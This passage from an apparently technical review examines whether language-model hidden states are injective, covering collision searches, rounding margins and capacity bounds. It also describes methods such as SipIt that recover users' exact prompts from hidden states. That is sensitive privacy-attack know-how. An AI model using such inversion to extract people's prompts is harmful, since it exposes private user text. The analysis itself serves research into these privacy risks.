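The assumption about positions matters even more, because without it some collisions are unavoidable. Rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position but do not change the values. In the first layer of such a model, all value vectors for the prompts "a" and "a a" are equal, and a weighted average of equal vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights. Both positions of "a a" therefore get the same state as "a" alone. The same argument applies to every later layer, so h is zero here for every choice of parameters.

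Many models place a special start token before each prompt. This breaks the tie between prompts of different lengths, because attention then averages two different values in proportions that depend on the length. But the published proof uses position embeddings to separate such prompts, so rotary models need a new construction. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) states that, at each layer, the map from prompts to last-token states is either non-injective for all parameters or injective for almost all. For a rotary model without a start token, it is non-injective for all parameters.

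In practice, initialisation also differs from what the theorem assumes. Developers usually start biases at 0 and the scales of the normalisation layers at 1, so the initial parameters don't have a joint density. The result still holds before training, because the parameter settings that separate two prompts can use the same zeros and ones. For trained models, the density argument must be modified. The trained parameters are an analytic function of the random initial values and the step sizes together. If all step sizes are zero, training changes nothing and the prompts remain separable, so h can't be zero for every combination of initial values and step sizes. Almost every choice of step sizes therefore avoids collisions, but the argument doesn't rule them out for a particular value such as 0.001.

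*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* proves that injectivity also survives training with other optimisers if their steps satisfy a mild condition, which again prevents the steps from mapping a set of parameters with positive volume to one with zero volume. Applying the result to Adam requires checking that condition.

The prompts must come from a discrete set because a continuous map can't fit two arbitrary vectors of 768 numbers into one vector of 768 numbers without collisions. Limiting their length makes the set finite, so distinct states have a smallest distance between them. Without that limit, a countably infinite set of prompts would still collide with probability zero, but their states could be arbitrarily close together. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) constructs pairs of sequences whose last-token states get closer as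 the sequences grow, until floating-point numbers can't distinguish them.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed collection called The Pile, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair. Their plots of the distances mark 10⁻⁶ as the collision threshold. In the check itself, they count two states as equal if every coordinate agrees within a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ plus an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

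No pair collided in any model or layer. These are the smallest distances for four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, and three GPT-2 models and three Gemma 3 models show the same trend. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance also rises with prompt length, then levels off. This doesn't conflict with the shrinking distances in *Transformers need glasses!*, because that paper uses sequences built to be alike, while the prompts here are mostly unrelated texts.

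The ICLR version adds searches on models with rounded weights, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, which also found no collisions. It also gives a second set of last-layer minima for unrounded models: 1.274 for Llama, 1.136 for Mistral and 8.780 for Phi-4-mini. These values disagree with the first set, but all are far above the threshold. A minimum depends heavily on which prompts are sampled, however. The closest pairs that the researchers inspected in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, usually differing only in line breaks at the end.

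A second search took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token of the vocabulary to each, and compared the results in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. The researchers report more than 343 billion pairs per model. Since n prompts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, we can check this and the other counts:

| Comparison | Pairs from the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 sampled prompts | 5.0 billion | About 5 billion |
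| All single-token prompts, Gemma3-1B (262,144 tokens) | 34.4 billion | 34 billion (ICLR), 34 trillion (preprint) |
| Ten prompts with every next token, Gemma3-1B | 343.6 billion | More than 343 billion |
| Ten prompts with every next token, GPT-2 Small (50,257 tokens) | 12.6 billion | More than 343 billion |

The preprint overstates the number of single-token pairs by a factor of 1,000, which the ICLR version corrects. Both versions attribute Gemma's count to GPT-2 Small. Both also say that checking all single-token prompts is impractical, although the second search made ten times as many comparisons on Gemma as that check would need.

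The count for Gemma fits only if the researchers compared continuations of the same prompt, since comparing across all ten prompts would have produced about 3.4 trillion pairs. The two prompts in each pair therefore differ only in their last token. That token's embedding goes directly into the state being measured, so these are among the easiest prompts to tell apart. The similarity of the ten original prompts also makes no difference. A harder test would append the same token to two of the original prompts and compare the resulting hidden states.

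In another experiment, the researchers took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". Because the last tokens were identical, any difference between their hidden states had to come through attention. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of passages, the smallest distance between states in the first layer was 0.012 for Mistral, 0.046 for Llama and 0.087 for Phi-4-mini. By the last layer, the smallest distance had grown to between 3.5 and 18.9, depending on the model. The hidden states therefore still reflect the earlier text even when it has no bearing on the next word.

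### How much does injectivity tell us?

A blog post about the paper, also titled *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argues that the result is less surprising than it sounds. Prompts form a discrete set, while hidden states lie in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it would be stranger if an ordinary function did make them coincide. The post calls the collision search a sanity check that is "not very significant", partly because the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. (It also describes analytic functions as locally polynomial, which is wrong, as the exponential function shows, but the objection doesn't depend on this.)

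The proof supports the objection. Besides analyticity, it needs only one artificial parameter setting for each pair of prompts, and it uses nothing about language or what the model has learned. It works for any finite number of prompts. In exact arithmetic, hidden states of just four numbers could distinguish all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ GPT-2 prompts, but that would not show that the model remembers its prompts well. A proof was still needed, because an architecture can give two inputs the same hidden state for every choice of parameters, as the collision between "a" and "a a" in rotary models shows.

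The search for collisions doesn't distinguish useful states from useless ones either. A hash function that turns each prompt into a random-looking 64-bit number would almost certainly pass, since we would expect about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ collisions among 5 billion pairs. But no simple decoder could read anything about the prompt from that number.

Nikolaou and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". In exact arithmetic this is correct, provided that "information" means whatever distinguishes one prompt from another. But that information is also present in every layer, in a network with random weights and in the raw text, so its presence can't explain why a probe succeeds at one layer and fails at another, or why it works only after training. Those are differences in usable information, and a researcher can still take a failed probe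 as a sign that the model hasn't made the label easy to read.

Even the model may be unable to use a difference that exists between two hidden states. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the states of easily confused tokens stay very close. For numbers such as 1847 and 1849, the distance stayed small even in the last layer. They also derive a bound showing that an MLP of any width can't separate such a pair without becoming unstable on other inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* treats a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

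The theorem does rule out exact erasure. Feucht and colleagues found that linear probes can no longer identify the pieces of "northeastern" from the hidden state at its last piece in Llama-2-7b. If the theorem extends to that model, which uses rotary embeddings, the hidden state still determines the pieces but encodes them in a different form. The theorem also makes it possible to recover a prompt by searching for the tokens that reproduce its hidden states, as Nikolaou and colleagues do with an algorithm called SipIt.

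*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) applies the analytic argument to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Real prompts produce only a finite number of states, which occupy no volume in the space of possible states. A steered state therefore almost surely matches none of them, which means no user could produce it by typing a prompt. This conclusion, too, is only about exact equality, and some prompt might still produce a state similar enough to make the model behave the same way.

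### From hidden states to output probabilities

Different hidden states may still lead to the same predictions. The final normalisation largely removes a state's scale, so (1, −1) and (2, −2) come out almost the same, and the output matrix may map some directions to zero. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem to the model's next-token probabilities, and presents the extension as an immediate consequence of the original proof.

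The probabilities are also an analytic function of the parameters, so the proof needs only one new parameter setting for each pair of prompts. Hu and colleagues start from the earlier construction and choose the embeddings so that the two final states remain different after normalisation. They then set the first row of the output matrix to one normalised state, the second row to the other, and all remaining rows to zero. The first token in the vocabulary then scores highest for one prompt, and the second token scores highest for the other. The argument about training and all the assumptions stay the same.

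The result concerns exact probabilities over the whole vocabulary, not the text that a model writes. Many prompts lead to the answer "yes", but the probabilities behind that answer can still differ slightly from prompt to prompt. Identical answers therefore don't disprove the original theorem, although the blog post says that thousands of users on X shared ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly did.

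Hu and colleagues use the extension to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. In their main example, a system prompt tells a model to love cats, and the model then continues sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers can also come to prefer cats. If every system prompt leads to different probabilities, then unlimited, unfiltered data sampled from the full distribution would identify the original prompt, because it would fit the numbers better than any other.

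In practice, someone still has to find the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B and four animals, the true prompts had an average loss of 0.410 on the numbers, compared with 0.523 for an empty prompt. The researchers' search method reached 0.437, and 18 of its 20 prompts named the right animal, though their wording differed from the original. Seven other methods, including searches that replace one token at a time, were run 20 times each and never produced a prompt that named the animal.

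## How far apart hidden states lie and what rounding does to them

The injectivity theorem guarantees that different prompts get different hidden states, but it sets no lower limit on the difference. Computers store each coordinate of a state with a limited number of digits, so two states that differ only beyond the last stored digit are stored as the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Mikael von Strauss, November 2025) therefore measures how far apart the states lie and how much rounding they tolerate.

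### Margin and movement per token

Take a finite set of prompts and write F(s) for the last-token state of prompt s at some layer. The margin is the smallest distance between the states of any two different prompts:

m = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖.

The co-Lipschitz constant also takes account of how different the prompts are. It divides each distance by the number of positions at which the two prompts have different tokens, and keeps the smallest ratio:

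α = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / (number of differing tokens).

It is the least that the state moves per changed token, and it applies only to prompts of equal length. For example, suppose that states are single numbers, and that "the cat sat" has the state 0, "the dog sat" 0.6 and "a dog ran" 1.0:

| Pair | Distance | Differing tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat / the dog sat | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
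| the dog sat / a dog ran | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| the cat sat / a dog ran | 1.0 | 3 | 0.33 |

The margin is 0.4 and the co-Lipschitz constant is 0.2. The constant cannot exceed the margin because different prompts differ in at least one token.

A single unusual pair can determine either minimum, so von Strauss reports 1% quantiles. For the margin, he finds the distance from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbour and takes the value that 1% of these distances fall below. For the co-Lipschitz constant, he draws 50,000 random pairs of prompts and takes the 1% quantile of their ratios. He also gives normalised versions of both numbers, divided by the average length of the layer's states, because doubling every state would double all the distances without making the states easier to tell apart relative to their size.

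### States survive any change smaller than half the margin

Suppose the two closest states are m apart and a perturbation moves each state by at most r. By the triangle inequality, every pair of states is still at least m − 2r apart, so no two states collide if r is smaller than m/2. This limit is exact, because moving the two closest states by m/2 each, to their midpoint, makes them collide.

The result holds whatever moves the states, whether rounding or noise that a developer adds to hide the prompt. Bell (2026) studies such noise in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* uses the same bound for a smaller set, the prompts that share a known beginning and differ only in the next token. This set has fewer pairs of prompts, so its margin is at least as large as the full set's.

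Rounding to multiples of a step δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2. A state with d coordinates therefore moves by at most √d · δ/2, and this is less than m/2 whenever

δ < m / √d.

Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, so the step has to be smaller than m/64. Von Strauss sets the step separately for each layer, from the largest absolute value R that any coordinate takes in any of that layer's states. With b bits per coordinate, the step is 2R / (2ᵇ − 1), which gives

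- at 8 bits, 2R/255 < m/64, so R must be less than about 2m;
- at 4 bits, 2R/15 < m/64, so R must be less than about m/8.

### Results for Llama-3 and Qwen

Von Strauss started from 100,000 texts, mostly film reviews and web pages, cut them to a fixed number of tokens (typically 512) and removed duplicates. He ran them through Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion, and counted two states as a collision only if they agreed in every bit. His "full precision" is bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. For the tests at 8 and 4 bits, he rounded the recorded states but did not feed them back into the model. The results therefore apply to stored states, not to models that compute with 4-bit numbers.

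He found no collisions in any model at full precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits some states collided, mostly in the deeper layers, with 1,713 colliding pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A count of pairs can overstate the damage, since just 59 prompts that share one state produce 1,711 pairs.

He also counted near-collisions, pairs of states that lie close together. In full precision, only the early layers had an appreciable share of pairs within 0.01 of each other, and almost no pairs in any layer were within 0.0001. After 4-bit rounding, near-collisions occurred at every depth and rose sharply in the last third of the layers.

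The margin grows with depth, as the smallest distances did in Nikolaou and colleagues' search for collisions. Most of this growth comes from the increasing norm of the states. After normalisation, the margin and the co-Lipschitz constant stay roughly flat across layers, so later layers don't separate prompts better relative to the size of their states.

Normalised values are similar within a model family regardless of model size, but Llama's are higher than Qwen's by a roughly constant amount. Von Strauss regards these values as a fingerprint of architecture and training. But the experiment covers only two families, which is too few to determine whether the architecture, the training data or the tokeniser causes the difference.

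He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked both normalised values at its last layer. The margin stayed at about 0.2 and the co-Lipschitz constant at about 0.002. Both were close to their values before training, when the weights were random, so neither can show what the network has learned.

For prompts of 16 to 512 tokens, the normalised margin hardly changed with length, but the co-Lipschitz constant fell. Von Strauss concludes that a model compresses long prompts more, so that each changed token moves the state less. However, his estimate uses random pairs of texts, which differ at almost every position, so it is close to the distance between the two texts divided by the prompt length. That length is 32 times as large at 512 tokens as at 16, so the estimate would fall even if the distances stayed the same.

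The values for GPT-2 fit this explanation. If its prompts also had 512 tokens, a ratio of 0.002 would mean a distance of about one average state length, which is plausible for unrelated texts. The drop was stronger in the larger models, so arithmetic may not explain all of it. Measuring how far one changed token moves a state would require changing single tokens at different positions. Nikolaou and colleagues varied only the last token in their search for collisions.

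### The guarantee needs the true minimum

The rounding condition requires the true margin, but von Strauss compares R with 1% quantiles. Among 100,000 prompts, about 1,000 have a neighbour closer than the quantile, and the condition doesn't rule out collisions between those pairs. He reports that at 8 bits the condition holds in every layer and no collisions occur, while at 4 bits it fails in the deeper layers, where collisions do occur. The agreement at 8 bits depends on using the quantile instead of the true margin.

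For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues give true minima over a different sample of 100,000 prompts. These are the limits that follow from them:

| Layer | Smallest distance | Largest safe step | Largest allowed R at 8 bits | Largest allowed R at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.000016 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Middle | 0.129 | 0.0020 | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| Last | 0.620 | 0.0097 | 1.24 | 0.073 |

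With 4,096 coordinates per state and 100,000 prompts, about 400 million numbers per layer would have to stay within these limits. The 8-bit limit for the first layer would also restrict every state to a length of at most 0.13, which real states are unlikely to meet. A layer with near-collisions only 0.01 apart is also unlikely to meet its limit, since it needs R below 0.02.

The states remained distinct after 8-bit rounding anyway, because the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Two states collide only if all 4,096 coordinates round to the same values, so a single coordinate that differs by more than one step keeps them apart. The condition covers the worst case, where the difference is spread evenly over all coordinates. Even then, a collision is very unlikely if the coordinates fall at random between the rounding boundaries. If each coordinate differs by a tenth of a step, it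 has a 90% chance of rounding to the same value in both states, and the chance that all 4,096 do so independently is 0.9⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. The absence of collisions at 8 bits is therefore no evidence that the condition held.

This reasoning fails when the step is much larger than most coordinates, which a single extreme value can cause at 4 bits. If the largest coordinate in a layer is 30 and most others are around 1, the 4-bit step is 2 × 30/15 = 4, and every coordinate between −2 and 2 becomes zero. Prompts then share a state if their few large coordinates round to the same values. At 8 bits the step is only 0.24, and most coordinates stay nonzero.

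Extreme values may also explain why collisions cluster in the deeper layers even though the normalised margin is flat there. If the largest coordinate grows faster than the average length of the states, the rounding step grows faster than the distances between them. Von Strauss acknowledges that outliers may inflate the step, and suggests that clipping them or giving each coordinate its own scale would reduce the distortion. The 1,713 colliding pairs come from one deliberately simple rounding scheme, and a better one might produce fewer collisions with the same four bits.

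Rounding a model's weights is a different operation. It changes the function that the model computes, but the resulting states can still have 16-bit or 32-bit coordinates. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models and measured the smallest distance between last-layer states:

| Model | Unrounded weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
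| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

They write that rounding more than doubles the smallest distance. This is true of all three models at 8 bits, but only of Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. Because they don't normalise the distances, the increase might mean only that models with rounded weights produce longer state vectors, so it doesn't show that rounding makes prompts easier to tell apart.

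### Prompts that a sample misses

Llama's vocabulary allows about 10²⁶¹⁵ prompts of 512 tokens, so a sample of 100,000 covers almost none of them. The larger problem is that the sampled texts are mostly unrelated, while the closest states probably belong to prompts that are nearly alike. Jaiswal and colleagues built pairs of such prompts from 250 template sentences, with each pair differing only in a token such as 1847 or 1849. A random sample of reviews and web pages would hardly ever contain pairs like these.

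Long repetitions also bring hidden states close together. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, to count the 1s in a sequence, and compared its final state with the state for the same sequence with another 1 added. At about fifty 1s, the largest difference in any coordinate was already close to the smallest that the number format can represent. With random digits in place of the 1s, the states came together more slowly. In a similar task, where the model had to copy a string of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

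This happens because attention computes averages, and one more copy of a repeated token barely changes an average. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to each of n ones, with value 1, and to a question token, with value 0. Its output is 50/51 ≈ 0.98039 for 50 ones and 51/52 ≈ 0.98077 for 51. In this range bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so both outputs round to 251/256. If the model has no other information about the length, it can't give different answers to the two prompts.

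Barbero and colleagues prove that such states converge, assuming that the influence of position information fades with distance. Lower-precision number formats make the states collide at shorter lengths. A margin measured on ordinary text would not predict these collisions.

### More prompts than states

For long enough prompts, collisions are certain in any fixed number format. A state with d coordinates of b bits each can take at most 2^(db) different values, while a vocabulary V allows |V|ᴸ prompts of L tokens. The prompts can all have different states only if

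L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to bound how many tokens a model can generate from a single input vector. The formula also applies to a single hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a state at 16 bits holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Each token from the vocabulary of 128,256 can carry up to 16.97 bits, so the limit is 3,862 tokens. At 3,863 tokens there are about 16,000 times as many prompts as possible states, so some prompts must share a state, whatever the weights are. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens.

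| Model and format | Bits per state | Longest prompts that could all have different states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits | 65,536 | 3,862 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 bits | 32,768 | 1,931 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 16,384 | 965 tokens |
| GPT-2 Small, 32 bits | 24,576 | 1,573 tokens |
| GPT-2 Small, 16 bits | 12,288 | 786 tokens |

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so there are enough possible states at 32 bits for every prompt to have its own, but not at 16 bits. If the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts had 512 tokens, the 4-bit collisions weren't inevitable, because 16,384 bits are enough to give every prompt of that length its own state. The rounding scheme left most of the states unused.

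The argument doesn't show which prompts collide. Almost all sequences of 3,863 tokens are gibberish, and meaningful text carries fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable. If a token carried 4 bits on average, 65,536 bits would be enough for 16,384 tokens. So even at lengths well beyond 3,862 tokens, all ordinary texts of the same length could have different states, although some random sequences collide.

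Models also seem to use only part of the available capacity. Kuratov and colleagues kept Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed and trained a single input vector for each text to make the model reproduce the text from that vector alone. This worked for up to 1,568 tokens of text from books, with at least 99% correct. For random words, which the model can't guess from context, the maximum was 792 tokens, about a fifth of the theoretical limit. These figures measure how much the model can read from a vector trained for this purpose, not how much its hidden states retain about a prompt.

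*Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) tested how numerical precision affects a small transformer's ability to check whether two sequences are equal. The network had one layer, two attention heads and vectors of four numbers. With 32-bit numbers it was 100% accurate at length 100. The paper's formula gives the network a capacity of 160 bits with 16-bit numbers and 80 bits with 8-bit numbers. Accuracy remained fairly high with 16-bit numbers, but with 8-bit numbers the network did poorly at length 100. At lengths up to 50, one 8-bit format still worked fairly well and another did worse, so having enough bits doesn't guarantee success.

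### Why the theorem still holds

The injectivity theorem assumes exact real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, so the count of bits doesn't contradict it. Injectivity requires only that the margin be greater than zero, and a packing argument shows how small the margin must be for long prompts.

Suppose that N states lie in a ball of radius r and are at least m apart. Balls of radius m/2 around the states don't overlap, and all of them fit into a ball of radius r + m/2. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

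N ≤ (1 + 2r/m)ᵈ, and therefore m ≤ 2r / (N^(1/d) − 1).

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) uses the first inequality to limit the number of outputs a model can produce from prompts of a given length. For all 4,096-token prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the second inequality limits the margin to about r/64,000. For all 10,000-token prompts, the limit is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ r. These margins can be positive, as the theorem requires, but they are too small for 16-bit rounding to preserve every difference.

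Meyer and colleagues assume that rounding uses equal steps everywhere, although floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero. They also work out a version for unequal steps. The count of bits doesn't need this correction, because 16 bits can represent at most 65,536 values, however the format spaces them.

The theorem's "probability zero" guarantee also doesn't carry over to a computer, which can represent only finitely many parameter settings. A finite set has zero volume, so the theorem alone can't rule out collisions at any of those settings. For a particular model and set of prompts, the evidence has to come from measured distances between hidden states.

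The limit of 3,862 tokens applies only to the last-token state. Someone who has the states at every position gets another 65,536 bits with each token, nearly 4,000 times the number needed to identify that token.

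## Reconstructing the exact prompt from hidden states

SipIt, a search algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position of a layer. It measures identifiability by using a search as the decoder. If the search returns the right prompt, the hidden states must have identified that prompt.

### One token at a time

In a decoder-only model, the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. Given the first t − 1 tokens, SipIt appends each vocabulary token in turn, runs the model and compares the new state with the observed one. The injectivity theorem implies that two different tokens after the same prefix almost surely give different states, so only one candidate matches. SipIt adds that token to the prefix and moves on to the next position.

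Take a vocabulary of three tokens with the values a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4. In a toy model, the state at each position is the token's own value plus the average of all values up to and including that position. The secret prompt is "c a b", which gives the states 8, 3.5 and 4.33:

| Position | Observed state | Known prefix | State if a | State if b | State if c | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
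| 1 | 8 | – | 2 | 4 | 8 | c |
| 2 | 3.5 | c | 3.5 | 5 | 8 | a |
| 3 | 4.33 | c a | 3 | 4.33 | 7 | b |

For a three-token prompt and a vocabulary of three tokens, the search needs at most 3 × 3 = 9 tests, although there are 27 possible prompts. In general, a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| tests, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, this is about a million tests, compared with 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

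The order in which SipIt tests tokens affects only its speed. It uses gradients to try likely tokens first. It replaces the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector and moves that vector in the direction that brings the model's state closer to the observed one. After each step, it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector, and stops at the first match.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing candidate tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took an average of 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method, took an average of 6,133 seconds and recovered none. It is a weak baseline, though, because its designers built it to find prompts that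 have a desired effect, not to recover the original wording.

The researchers also ran SipIt on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. They take the similar percentages as confirmation that the work grows in proportion to vocabulary size, but two models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for that. They also present this as a test of robustness to noise, but if the search used the same rounded model that produced the states, the correct candidate would match without any noise.

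### What the search has to observe

SipIt needs the hidden states at every position of one layer, and the model's weights to run candidate tokens. A server that computes the later layers of a model for somebody else might have both. The injectivity theorem, by contrast, concerns only the last token's state.

In the toy model, the last state doesn't determine the prompt, because "a c b" also ends in 4.33. The theorem almost surely rules out such ties in the models it covers, but it doesn't give a way to find the prompt. With only the last state, we can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest, so a simple search would have to try whole prompts. The ICLR version of the paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves an efficient algorithm for the last state to future work. The description of SipIt in the October 2025 preprint doesn't mention the limitation.

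Some later papers don't make this difference clear. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* presents the theorem as a result about the whole sequence of states, which is true but weaker than what Nikolaou and colleagues proved. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* says the theorem shows that two different prompts have different states at every position. This is false for any two prompts that start with the same token, because their states at position 1 are identical.

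*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover a text from its last token's state alone. A small network, trained on 640,000 Wikipedia passages, turned this state into several vectors, which a second language model received in place of word embeddings and used to write out the text. On new passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered about half of the words. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap regardless of order, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. Performance fell sharply when the researchers paired the states with unrelated texts, so the second model wasn't just guessing typical Wikipedia sentences.

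The reconstructions preserve the general topic better than the details. For a passage about films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, the method produced text about the 80th. With Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to an information bottleneck in the last state. But 64 tokens from Llama's vocabulary carry at most 1,086 bits, and a state of 4,096 16-bit values can hold 65,536 bits. The state may therefore contain the missing words in a form that this decoder hasn't learned to decode.

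### A search that commits only once

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski study a variant of SipIt's search on GPT-2 Small. Like SipIt, the variant adjusts a continuous vector at each position, but it tests real tokens only after the adjustment is finished. It then tests the tokens nearest to the vector in order of distance and commits to the first one that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it commits to the nearest token.

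They ran three configurations on prompts of 10 tokens from web pages:

| Configuration | Maximum steps per token | Candidates per token | Prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider candidate window for the rise from 66.9% to 97.5%, but the last configuration also doubles the number of steps. In a separate experiment with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps gave an exact match of about 84%, so the extra steps may account for roughly half of the improvement. The window's size matters because a wider window brings the method closer to an exhaustive search, and 10,000 candidates are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary.

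On the same 100 prompts, the baseline recovered 73%, the high-accuracy version 96% and SipIt 100%. SipIt was also much faster, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 17.8 and 30.6 for the other two.

Most errors involved the common words and punctuation marks whose embeddings lie close together. Of 542 wrong tokens in the baseline run, 417 (77%) began with a space, which in GPT-2 marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that names, technical terms and random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose. Measuring how much easier would require a failure rate for each type of token, because common words would be the most frequent errors even if every token were equally likely to fail. Most tokens in English text also begin with a space, so 77% may be close to their normal share.

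The method makes its errors easy to detect. After choosing each token, the researchers feed it to the model and measure how far the resulting state is from the observed one. For prompts recovered exactly, the accumulated error stays around 10⁻¹¹. A wrong token makes the error jump, and every later position adds to it because the prefix is now wrong. By the end of the prompt, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

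The toy model shows the same effect. If we had wrongly chosen b as the first token, the candidates at position 2 would give 2.5, 4 and 7, and none would match the observed 3.5. We can see this mismatch without knowing the original prompt. After such a jump, we can go back to that position and test the rest of the vocabulary. SipIt never needs to do this, since it keeps testing candidates until one matches.

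### Three scores for the same reconstruction

Exact match is the percentage of prompts with every token correct. Token accuracy is the percentage of positions with the right token. Słowikowski and Majewski's similarity score compares characters and gives partial credit for near misses. If each word is one token and a search returns "born in 1964" instead of "born in 1967", exact match is 0%, token accuracy is 67%, and similarity is 0.92, because 11 of the 12 characters agree.

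The baseline run reconstructed 66.9% of prompts exactly, with an average similarity of 0.918. It made 542 errors in about 4,500 tokens, a token accuracy of about 88%. If errors were independent, only 0.88¹⁰, or 28%, of the prompts would have been correct. The actual share is much higher because errors cluster. One wrong token makes the prefix wrong for all later positions, so all 542 errors fall in about 149 failed prompts.

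Exact match also depends on prompt length. If token errors are independent and token accuracy is 96%, the exact-match rate would be 66% for 10 tokens, 44% for 20 and 2% for 100. Similarity can be high even when exact recovery often fails. The fast configuration recovered only 10% of Wikipedia prompts exactly, but its average similarity was 0.711.

Exact match is the strictest test of whether the hidden states identify the prompt. For privacy it can be too strict, because a reconstruction with a misplaced comma may still reveal a diagnosis. Similarity scores can be too lenient, because one wrong digit in a date or dose barely lowers them.

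### A failed search doesn't show that information is missing

The three configurations read the same kind of hidden state from the same model. The fast version failed on 65% of the web prompts, but SipIt's perfect score on such prompts suggests that the states identified all of them. The failures came from stopping too early or testing too few tokens.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A simple method assigns every position an adjustable mixture of all vocabulary tokens and optimises the mixtures until the model's states match the observed ones. The optimisation got stuck on the deeper layers, and even for the first layer its output shared no tokens with the original text. A researcher who had tried only this method might have concluded that the states no longer contained the text.

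Dong and colleagues first search for input embeddings that reproduce the hidden states, then find the tokens closest to those embeddings. For deep layers, they build the embeddings from a set of basis vectors, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust and helps keep the search from getting stuck. Using states from the middle layer, this method recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token F1 of 86.88 out of 100. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that occur in the original with the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction. It ignores order, so reconstructing "man bites dog" as "dog bites man" would score 100.

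Only a collision, in which two different prompts produce the same hidden state, would show that the state doesn't identify its prompt. Recovering the prompt is much stronger evidence that the state identifies it than a failed search is that it doesn't, provided that the decoder didn't just guess likely text. SipIt rules out such guessing by checking each token against the observed state, but a trained decoder needs a separate control.

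### Trained inverters that see less

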